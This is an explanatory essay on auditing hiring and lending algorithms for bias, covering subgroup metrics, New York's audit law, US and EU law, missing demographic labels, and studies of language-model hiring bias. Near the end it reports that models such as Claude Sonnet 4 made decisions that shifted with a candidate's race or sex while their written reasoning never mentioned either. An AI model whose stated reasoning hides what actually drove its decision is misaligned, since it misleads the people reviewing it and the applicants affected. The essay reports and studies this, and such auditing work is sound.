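The impact ratios for race, sex, race combined with sex, and age are all 1.00. But among applicants under 40, women have a 20% chance of selection and men have an 80% chance, while among older applicants those rates are reversed. Only a table that combined age with sex would show this gap.

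The four-fifths rule doesn't require such a neat balance, which real tools are unlikely to reach by accident. A partial balance may keep every listed ratio above 0.8. An engineer who debiases a tool separately for race, sex and age also has no particular reason to avoid such a result.

### Why auditors cannot simply lengthen the list

Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of subgroups, so ten attributes make 1,024. An employer with 10,000 applicants would have an average of about ten people in each.

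Ten people are far too few to show whether a tool disadvantages a subgroup. Suppose the tool ignores group membership and selects each person with a probability of one half. It would select three or fewer of the ten people in about 176 of the 1,024 subgroups. The impact ratio adds to the problem because it compares every subgroup with the one that has the highest selection rate. That subgroup would probably have nine or ten people selected by chance, so the others would need at least eight to reach a ratio of 0.8. About 968 of the 1,024 would fail, although the tool treated everyone alike. An auditor could require stronger statistical evidence before reporting a failure, but would then miss many subgroups that the tool actually disadvantaged.

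Kearns and his co-authors handle small groups by weighting each gap by the group's size. In their version of statistical parity, every subgroup g in some large collection must satisfy

(share of applicants in g) × |selection rate of g − overall selection rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small tolerance. This makes it possible to check a great many subgroups without false alarms from the tiny ones, but it also gives the members of small groups less protection. In the city's example, a tool that rejected all 17 Native American women would score 0.0066 × 0.475, or about 0.003. A shortfall of one percentage point for a group containing half of all applicants would score 0.005, and so count as worse. The paper also proves that finding the subgroup with the worst violation is computationally hard in general, even for fairly simple kinds of subgroup.

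### Groups that no law names and no form records

The subgroups discussed so far all combine familiar attributes. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, a 2022 article by the Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter, argues that algorithms also create new groups. Some are recognisable, such as dog owners, and others have no ordinary name, such as people whose browser and scrolling habits resemble those of past defaulters. The job candidates whom Retorio's video tool marked down for lacking a bookshelf were such a group, and comparisons between protected groups can miss the harm to them.

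The law often protects characteristics that people cannot change, or should not have to. Wachter argues that people cannot in practice change which algorithmic group they belong to. An applicant doesn't know that the group exists, may have no concept for it, and cannot deliberately leave it. Retraining the model may also move her into another group without warning. She cannot join other members in protest, because none of them know they belong to the group.

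It is hard to decide how far this argument extends, because any criterion divides applicants into groups, and an employer may reasonably reject slow typists for a typing job. Judging someone by her browser seems wrong because it has nothing to do with the work. If so, adding groups to the list is the wrong remedy. Someone who reads the model's features could object to browser type without knowing who uses which browser.

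*Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, a 2021 paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues on AI's effects on queer communities, discusses a different gap. Sexual orientation and gender identity are often missing from the records that group metrics depend on, and people may not be able to describe them in fixed categories. Recording them can also be dangerous, because a leaked file could reveal a person's orientation to their family or employer, or to the police in countries that criminalise homosexuality.

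Auditing selection rates by sexual orientation would require recording applicants' orientation, which makes it a poor idea even where the law forbids such discrimination, as New York's does. A tester could instead submit the same résumé twice, once with voluntary work for a gay rights charity and once with similar work for another charity, and compare the scores. This avoids recording anyone's orientation, but it detects only a reaction to the cue that the tester thought of.

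### The case for a short list

Defenders of short lists can reasonably reply that an employer can calculate 23 sets of figures and an official can check them. The Comptroller's findings suggest that the city could barely manage even this. A law that protected every conceivable group would give officials nothing definite to enforce.

They can also reply that race and sex are on the list because employers kept excluding the same people for generations. If one company rejects someone because of her browser, she can apply to another, but a Black applicant in the 1950s could expect the same refusal at many companies. A list based on this history directs attention to harms that accumulate.

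The historical reply is weaker when many employers buy the same tool, because the same arbitrary preference can then affect an applicant at each company. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all published results from the same analyses of tools made by one vendor, HireVue.

History doesn't justify leaving age and disability off New York's list either. Federal law has prohibited age discrimination in employment since 1967 and has broadly protected disabled workers since 1990. Disability would be hard to audit, since it covers conditions with little in common and many applicants prefer not to disclose it. Age would be much easier, so its omission looks like the law's least defensible gap. Adding two age bands would raise the number of combinations from 14 to 28, which a large employer could manage.

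### Federal disparate-impact law since 2025

A low impact ratio can matter in court because, under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer may be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination. A plaintiff must show that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, but the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

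The Trump administration has largely turned against the doctrine. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that September the EEOC moved to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argued that the guidelines push employers into decisions based on race, and that disparate-impact liability should reach only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*).

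The office would presume that selection procedures are job-related and require an employer to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful, which almost any vendor could do. A plaintiff would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative existed. A low impact ratio would therefore seldom be enough to win a case.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, and Congress has not repealed the 1991 provision, so private plaintiffs can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California provisionally allowed a case against Workday, a maker of hiring software, to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, who claim its tools disadvantage them. A New York audit of the same tools would contain no figures on age. State and city discrimination laws also remain in force, and a published audit may now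 be more useful to a private plaintiff than to the federal government.

Meanwhile, the EEOC is withdrawing its guidance and the means of collecting data. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the agency voted in October 2026 to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants by criminal history.

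The EEOC had already voted in July to scrap the EEO-1 form. Morrissette (2026) urged readers of *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* to oppose the decision during the public comment period. Local Law 144 takes its categories from that form, so if the form disappears, New York may have to write its own list.

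## An audit experiment with missing race and sex labels

Most of the New York hiring audits were missing race or sex labels for some applicants. Many debiasing methods require these labels, and so does checking whether a gap has closed. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) studied the debiasing step in an experiment on US census data. Hiding labels changed an audit's recommendation less often than rerunning the audit did. But Tomar used everyone's true labels for the checking step, which an auditor with missing data cannot do.

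### Five methods and 560 audits

The data came from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Models had to predict whether a person had a high income, had a job, had public health insurance, or had recently moved house. For each task, Tomar divided the data into training and test sets in 28 ways, for example by training on earlier years and testing on a later one. Tomar ran each division with five random seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices, such as which people it samples. This gave 4 × 28 × 5 = 560 combinations.

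In each combination, a simulated auditor compared five candidates:

- Ordinary training, with no debiasing.
- Reweighting, the method Amsterdam used.
- Feature mixing, which adds artificial people to the training data by blending records from different states and years.
- Protected-group mixing, which blends records across races and sexes instead.
- Threshold optimisation, which gives each group its own cut-off score to satisfy equalized odds.

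The auditor recommended whichever candidate did best on a chosen criterion, and Tomar tried four criteria. One was the smallest equalized-odds gap among candidates whose accuracy was within one percentage point of that achieved by ordinary training. The other three did not limit how much accuracy could be lost.

Tomar then hid race and sex labels from the debiasing methods. He hid them at random in seven settings, leaving between 0% and 80% of them visible. In three others, the largest race-and-sex group kept its labels four times as often as everyone else. Ten settings, four criteria and 560 combinations give 22,400 comparisons with an audit that had every label.

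### Comparing hidden labels with a rerun

Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of the comparisons, but this does not by itself show that missing labels make an audit unreliable. When Tomar kept every label and changed only the seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons. The candidate methods often score almost the same, so a small disturbance can change which one is recommended.

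| Labels kept | Recommendation changed, labels hidden at random | Recommendation changed, labels hidden unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1% | not tested |
| 50% | 29.5% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| 10% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
| None | 60.2% | not applicable |

Only the setting with no labels exceeds the 53.8% baseline, and Tomar argues that this is an artefact. Reweighting and protected-group mixing need labels, so without them both produce the same model as ordinary training. The program broke such ties alphabetically, so it often reported a switch to ordinary training when reweighting would have given an identical model. Counting the identical models as one lowers the figure to 43.7%. This correction may lower the figure too much, because a team that loses all its labels does lose the reweighted model it would otherwise have chosen.

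The baseline is also inflated, because each rerun drew a new sample of people, whereas each audit with hidden labels used the same people as its full-label counterpart. Tomar calls this the main threat to the result. A rerun on the same people would change fewer recommendations, and some of the hidden-label rates might then exceed the baseline. When Tomar limited the auditor to three candidates, the rate with labels hidden unevenly and only 10% of them kept was slightly above the baseline, at 41.4% against 39.8%. The safer conclusion is that an audit's recommendation can be fragile even with complete data, and the results don't show that the labels hardly matter.

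### Gains on one attribute and losses for subgroups

Tomar also looked for fairness gerrymandering, in which a model seems fair by race and by sex but not by the two combined. Debiasing methods narrowed a race gap or a sex gap by at least one percentage point in 31,154 cases. In 69.9% of those cases, the gap between race-and-sex subgroups also widened by at least a point, or accuracy in the worst-served subgroup fell by at least half a point.

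The baseline came from pairs of training runs that used no debiasing and differed only in their seed. In some pairs, one run had a smaller race or sex gap than the other by chance. By the same definition, 55.0% of these chance improvements also came with a subgroup loss. The rate is so high partly because the subgroups were small. A typical subgroup had about 160 people in the test data, so one extra mistake lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points, which was enough to count as a loss.

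| Method | Gains that came with a subgroup loss |
|---|---|
| Reweighting | 29.6% |
| Feature mixing | 36.2% |
| Protected-group mixing | 65.4% |
| Threshold optimisation | 94.2% |
| Ordinary training, different seed | 55.0% |

Reweighting and feature mixing did better than chance on this test. Threshold optimisation did far worse, which accounts for most of the difference between 69.9% and 55.0%.

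These figures don't include the smallest groups. Tomar excluded any subgroup with fewer than 25 people in the test data, which left on average 12 of the 18 combinations of race and sex. New York's exemption for categories below 2% of the data has a similar effect, for a similar reason.

Tomar proposes that every audit report disclose nine things, including how often its recommendation changes on a rerun and how often the worst-served subgroup changes. Threshold optimisation changed which subgroup was worst served in 73.4% of the cases in which that subgroup's accuracy fell, but simply rerunning ordinary training changed it 58.4% of the time. An organisation that has the labels can do these checks with little extra effort, since the baseline takes only one more run.

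### Levelling down

Threshold optimisation narrowed the equalized-odds gap between race-and-sex subgroups by an average of 8.7 points. But it lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and in the worst-served subgroup, which the method was supposed to help.

Suppose a model can find 80% of the people with the outcome in one group while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. In another group, where the data are less informative, it can find only 60% at the same false positive rate. Lowering the second group's threshold would find more people with the outcome, but it would also wrongly flag more people without it. So the model can match both rates across the groups only by predicting less well for the first group than it could. With a dozen subgroups, the least predictable one limits how well the model can predict for all the others.

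Part of the 13.3-point loss arises because the other candidates maximised plain accuracy, whereas threshold optimisation maximised balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares classified correctly among people with the outcome and among people without it. If only 10% of people have the outcome, a model that flags nobody has a plain accuracy of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Measured by balanced accuracy, threshold optimisation did less damage, but it still lost 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points in the worst-served subgroup.

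An auditor who set a limit on lost accuracy would seldom have recommended the method, because only 1.7% of its gains came with accuracy within one point of ordinary training's. Among those gains, the rate of subgroup losses was 61.7%, which is not clearly different from the 55.0% baseline. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have had no reason to reject the method.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) makes a similar complaint. It uses "levelling down" to also cover making every group worse off. Most fairness research defines fairness as a smaller gap between groups, with as little loss of accuracy as possible, so a method can count as an improvement even if it helps nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object that this kind of equality no longer serves the reasons for wanting equality, and that developers rarely measure or report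 enough to justify the harm.

They propose "levelling up" through minimum rate constraints, which require results for every group to reach an acceptable standard. A hospital model that warns nurses of sepsis might catch 90% of cases in one group and 70% in another. Equalising the rates at 70% would make the model miss another 20 of every 100 cases in the first group without finding any more in the second. A minimum of 85% would make the hospital lower the alert threshold for the second group. Nurses would find more of that group's cases but answer more false alarms, and a five-point gap could remain.

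Levelling down has one reasonable defence, which Hardt and colleagues offered when they proposed equalized odds. If a developer cannot benefit from good predictions for one group until its predictions for the other groups improve, it has a reason to collect better data on those groups. This incentive might work on a bank, which loses money when its predictions get worse. In the hospital, the worse predictions would harm patients until the developer acted.

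### Inferring race from surname and address

Tomar used the true race and sex of everyone in the test data to make all the measurements and to choose the best candidate. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the person debiasing a model lacks labels but the person checking it has them. In practice the checker usually lacks them too. For example, American lenders must not discriminate by race, but they generally may not ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race.

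US financial regulators have therefore relied on estimates, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated.

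Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black. Her neighbourhood is home to one in 1,000 of the region's white residents and four in 1,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood shares gives 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for white and 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016 for Black. The estimated chance that she is Black is 0.0016/(0.0006 + 0.0016), or 73%. An auditor who assigns a race when its estimated probability is above 50% will count her as Black, but one who requires 80% will leave her out.

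Mistakes of this kind would do limited harm if they were unrelated to the decisions under audit. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain why they usually aren't, with an example that uses address alone. A lender receives 200 applications from two neighbourhoods:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer neighbourhood | 49 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 73 of 100 |
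| Poorer neighbourhood | 6 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 27 of 100 |
| Total | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The true gap in approval rates is 10 points in favour of group A. An auditor who knows only addresses would assign everyone in the richer neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poorer one to B, and would report a gap of 73 − 27 = 46 points. This estimate is too high because the 30 people from B mistaken for A live in the richer neighbourhood, where most applicants get loans, while the 30 people from A mistaken for B live in the poorer one, where most do not.

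Chen and colleagues propose splitting each person between the groups instead of assigning them to one. Everyone in the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B, and the reverse in the poorer one. The estimated approval rate for A is then (0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27)/100 = 59.2%, and for B it is 40.8%, a gap of 18.4 points. This estimate is better than 46 points but still nearly twice the true gap.

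How well the weighted method works depends on how the lender treats neighbours from different groups. The table below compares this case with another of their examples, in which the lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. The last row is a variation that swaps the two groups' approval rates within each neighbourhood.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Gap if each person gets one group | Gap if each person is split |
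|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours B among neighbours | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Favours A among neighbours | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

In the last row, the weighted estimate understates discrimination by a lender that prefers A to B even when they live in the same street. This is the sort of discrimination an auditor would most want to find. The estimate is exact when neighbours from the two groups have the same approval rate. More generally, it works if the information used to guess race includes everything that determined the decision. For a model, that would mean knowing the racial make-up of the people with each combination of inputs, which census figures rarely provide.

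US mortgage lenders record applicants' race, so researchers can check these methods on real decisions. Chen and colleagues hid the recorded race in about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012, then guessed it from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. Assigning each person to one group exaggerated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while the weighted estimate understated them. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in areas where their group was concentrated, and those were the applicants the method could identify.

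Requiring 90% certainty left 63% of applicants unclassified and exaggerated the gaps more than a 50% cut-off did. Chen and colleagues warn against simply choosing the lower cut-off, since it exaggerated them less only because two errors partly cancelled out.

These errors matter outside research. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over its car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics later pointed to evidence that the method overstates gaps. That evidence makes the size of the estimated harm doubtful, though it does not clear Ally. BISG also uses surnames, which were unavailable in the mortgage test, so its error may differ in size.

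### Bounds on a gap

An auditor can also calculate the largest and smallest gaps that fit the data instead of guessing the missing labels. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider an auditor with two datasets, one containing decisions and addresses and the other containing race and addresses. They prove that the auditor generally cannot determine the gap from these datasets, however large they are, because neither records both a person's race and the decision made about that person.

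The lending example shows how the bounds work. In the richer neighbourhood, the auditor knows that 70 of the 100 applicants belong to A and that 73 of the 100 got loans. At most 70 of the loans can have gone to A. Since B has only 30 members there, at least 43 must have. For a neighbourhood with n applicants, the rule is:

max(0, members of A + approvals − n) ≤ approved members of A ≤ min(members of A, approvals)

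In the poorer neighbourhood, with 30 members of A and 27 approvals, A could have received anywhere from 0 to 27 loans. Across both neighbourhoods, A received between 43 and 97 of the 100 loans, and B received the rest. The gap is therefore between 14 points in B's favour and 94 points in A's favour. This range includes the true figure of 10, but it also includes 18.4 and 46, and the two datasets give no grounds for preferring one to another.

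Better information narrows the range. If the lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, address determines every decision, and the range shrinks to the true gap of 40 points. The same happens if address predicts race perfectly. Kallus and colleagues tested the method on a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to link the datasets. The ranges always contained the true gap, but they were wide and none ruled out a gap of zero. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better and the ranges were narrow.

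In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations and can look up ethnicity by occupation in a census. Their program lists many possible populations that fit both sources and calculates the bank's fairness metrics for each. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range of calculated values always contained the true value.

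They also suggest using the average of the range as a single estimate, which seems less safe. Its errors averaged almost zero across the simulations, but individual errors had a spread of about 15 percentage points for the difference in approval rates and 0.41 for the impact ratio. A ratio only has to fall from 1 to below 0.8 to fail the four-fifths rule. The simulations also used just three yes-or-no variables, and computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

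Both kinds of bounds depend on the census accurately describing the people who apply. If Black residents of a neighbourhood apply for loans less often than their white neighbours, the census overstates the share of applicants who are Black, and the true gap may lie outside the calculated range. Still, a regulator can see from a range of −14 to 94 that the data cannot settle the question, while a single figure of 46 would hide that uncertainty.

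### Collecting the labels under EU law

The most direct solution is to ask people for their race, but European law makes this difficult. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, treats the problem as a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law, because an organisation may need the restricted data to find out whether it discriminates.

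Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, was meant to ease this conflict. It would have allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for hiring, lending and welfare, to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with a broader Article 4a on 27 July 2026, days before Article 10(5) was due to apply.

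Article 4a keeps the strict conditions. An organisation may use the data only if:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- it limits re-use and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonyms;
- it controls and documents who has access;
- no other party receives or accesses the data;
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
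- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers), as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems. One example in the regulation is tools that score applications for public permits and licences. In January 2026, EU data protection authorities urged that any such extension stay limited to what is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the political agreement on the law reinstated that standard.

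An organisation could use the weaknesses of inferred race and of bounds to help meet the first condition. If census data leave a range from −14 to 94 points, it can reasonably argue that other data will not do. Some of the remaining conditions do not suit auditors' needs. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would keep the labels from an outside auditor of the kind New York requires. The organisation might have to run the auditor's tests itself and hand over totals, as Amsterdam did for reporters. The deletion rule is also awkward, because Smart Check's bias reversed after the city thought it had fixed the problem. A city that had deleted its labels by then would have had to collect them again to notice the reversal.

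Article 4a permits organisations to look for bias, but it expressly creates no obligation to do so for deployers or for systems that are not high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have such a duty, but the Omnibus postponed it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even an organisation that wants the labels has to persuade people to supply them, and if those who expect discrimination are the most likely to refuse, some groups will have more missing labels than others.

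## Language models that pass a bias test and fail in realistic hiring

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing labels by inventing the job applicants. They can then give a model pairs of résumés that differ only in a few details, such as the name and pronouns. Economists have sent such pairs to human employers for decades, and with a language model researchers can cheaply repeat the test thousands of times.

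Early tests suggested that telling a language model not to discriminate was enough to remove race and sex bias from its hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) that such instructions stopped working when the prompt looked more like one an employer would write.

### Adding a company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks took 111 IT résumés and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

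- a reminder that discrimination by sex, race or pregnancy is illegal;
- an emphatic warning against discrimination in either direction, including in favour of historically disadvantaged groups;
- an instruction to check for hidden assumptions, and for requirements that might needlessly exclude protected groups;
- a long statement on fair hiring, which warned that favouring any race replaces one bias with another.

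In a simple test with little information about the job, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates to about two percentage points or less.

The researchers then added a company's name and a description of its culture, copied from the careers pages of Meta or General Motors. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. With the same anti-bias instructions, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Adding Meta's text raised Mistral Small's race gap from 2 points to 11. With the same text, the gap was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

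These figures are averages over the four instructions. The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company and instruction. Two of the instructions explicitly told the models not to favour disadvantaged groups, but they can't have worked well for Mistral. Its gap averaged 11 points across all four, so if no combination exceeded 15, those two instructions left an average gap of at least 7.

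The gaps were hard to predict, and their cause is still unclear. Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision removed the race gap in the Meta test, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's text caused the gaps, but deleting it left them about the same size. A prompt about a job at Palantir in Texas produced gaps in the same direction.

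The test was more realistic than earlier tests but still quite different from real hiring. Most of the prompts had no detailed job description, every job was in IT, and the test compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women.

### Testing in both directions

A tester who knows the history of discrimination in hiring might check only whether Black or female candidates do worse. Every model in this experiment would pass that check. Mistral's average interview rate in the realistic setting was 39.7%, so an 11-point gap would mean rates of about 45% for Black and 34% for white candidates. The impact ratio for white candidates would be 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. New York's method would catch this gap, but it would miss the same gap at a less selective employer, where rates of 90% and 79% would give a ratio of 0.88.

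Fairness gerrymandering can also hide a bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models scored Black men lower and Black women higher. These effects could cancel out in a comparison by race alone.

The direction of the bias has also changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in whether their names were typically Black or typically white. The table shows the oldest model and the four released in 2026. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

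| Model | Released | Gap in favour of white names | Pairs in which the name changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 points | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 points | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 points | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names about as much as human employers do in large field experiments. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and most favoured Black names.

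GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap, which Gao and colleagues describe as a move towards neutrality. But swapping the name changed its decision in 1,775 pairs, a larger share than for GPT-3.5-turbo. Only the white-named candidate got through in 871 of these pairs and only the Black-named one in 904, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Some of them may have nothing to do with race, since swapping one white name for another might also alter a close decision. A candidate who lost an interview because of her name still has a complaint, but comparing group averages can't reveal such cases.

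Gao and colleagues used a short prompt that asked for a one-word answer, without company culture text or a top-10% rule. Their audit is therefore closer to the simple test that earlier models had passed, and it doesn't show how the 2026 models would behave in the realistic test.

The result also depends on what the tester asks the model to decide. In the same audit, GPT-4o-mini put women through to the next stage 1.85 points more often than men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked the same model to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and its estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions. All five models they tested, most of them old, gave men higher estimates. Some of the difference came from wording, because the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic" and the male versions adjectives such as "decisive". When both versions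 used the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of eight comparisons. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that some models were up to three times as likely to hire women as men but recommended paying them about 89 cents for every dollar they recommended for men.

A model can also give two groups the same average score while judging them by different standards. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of invented freelancers and projects. Gender and ethnicity made little difference to the average score, but the model weighted the same qualifications differently depending on the candidate's apparent group. Suppose a model adds two points for long experience in one group and one point in another, but starts the second group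 half a point higher. If half of each group is experienced, the average scores match, but experienced members of the second group score half a point lower than experienced members of the first.

### Signals that remain without a name

Deleting names from résumés, a common remedy for bias, leaves other clues to a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white and of broadly similar academic standing (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's text in the prompt, models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. The gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and another that used General Motors' text and the top-10% rule.

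Colleges also differ in prestige and region, so race may not explain the whole gap. The best evidence that race mattered is that the gap became much smaller when the researchers applied an internal correction they had built from unrelated texts about Black and white people.

Models can also score racial groups differently when real applications have no names on them. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, removed names, locations and phone numbers from about 10,000 applications. GPT-4o gave scores at or above the median to 76.6% of Asian, 68.5% of white and 65.9% of Black applicants. GPT-4o had favoured Black candidates over white ones in the paired test with Meta's text.

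Both results can be right. The paired test isolates the effect of a signal by holding everything else constant, while the other study compares different people with different qualifications who applied for different jobs. A New York audit is more like the other study, so an employer could publish figures showing that Black applicants do worse while a paired test of the same model shows a preference for them. The other study's researchers work for Eightfold, a hiring software company whose own product came out best in it, but that doesn't affect the distinction between the two methods.

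Dialect is another signal, and researchers have found that it biases models in the opposite direction. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and three co-authors gave models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to writers of African American English and were more likely to convict them of crimes. The newer models of the time described Black people much more favourably when asked about them directly. Training on human feedback had improved these direct answers but had not removed the prejudice about dialect.

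*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai et al., 2025) adapted psychologists' tests of implicit association to language models, for instance by asking a model to pair a list of words with typically Black or white names. Models that rejected stereotypes when asked about them still produced stereotyped pairings. They also showed bias when choosing between two people, such as when deciding which candidate should supervise and which should do clerical work.

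Both studies tested models that are now old, including GPT-4, so their results are not evidence about current products. They still show why swapping names is a narrow test. Someone who writes a formal résumé in standard English may later answer an interview chatbot in African American English. A model could favour her at the résumé stage and mark her down in the interview.

### Written reasons that omit race

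A recruiter may not be able to catch a language model's bias by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models can write out before they answer. In tests where three commercial models made measurably biased decisions, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for words about race and sex, and also had GPT-4o check it. They found no mention of race or sex.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4, whose developer had trained it to reason at length, recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, without any acknowledgment of this in its reasoning. One of these résumés described about 20 years of military IT work. The model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her skills were transferable, despite "some format issues", but rejected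 "Todd Baker" on the grounds of the same military background and an outdated format.

Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so only someone who has both can see the problem. A recruiter who read only the one for Baker would learn that he lacked experience at modern technology companies, which is true.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of comparison. One language model reads a sample of applications and proposes factors that might affect decisions. Software then creates versions of each application with the factor strengthened or removed. The method reports a hidden bias if the factor significantly changes the tested model's decisions but the model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases that changed. In a test on loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and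 its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions.

The seven models in this study again favoured women and Black candidates, mostly by 3 to 5 points, on the résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used. In many other cases, sex or race came up in the reasoning too often for the bias to count as hidden, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding of no mentions. This may be because Arcuschin and colleagues used different prompts and counted a remark that sex was *not* a factor as a mention.

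Their method also makes testers less dependent on a list of protected groups. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured candidates with better Spanish by 4 points, but its output didn't mention this. Someone still has to decide whether that preference is unfair, since Spanish may be useful in the job. The method can test only the factors that the proposing model generates.

Recruiters may not overrule biased advice. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment in which 528 participants screened résumés alongside a simulated AI with racial preferences. Even when the AI was moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

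### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the models from the inside. As a language model processes a résumé, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. The researchers neutralised the patterns that track race and sex in four steps, which they applied to each layer:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people from two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
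2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies. Rescale the list to a length of 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the two groups differ.
3. Measure how far along u each average lies, and find the midpoint: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u). The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results.
4. Whenever the model processes a new text, move each activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint:

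v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

To correct for race and sex together, the method subtracts one such term for each.

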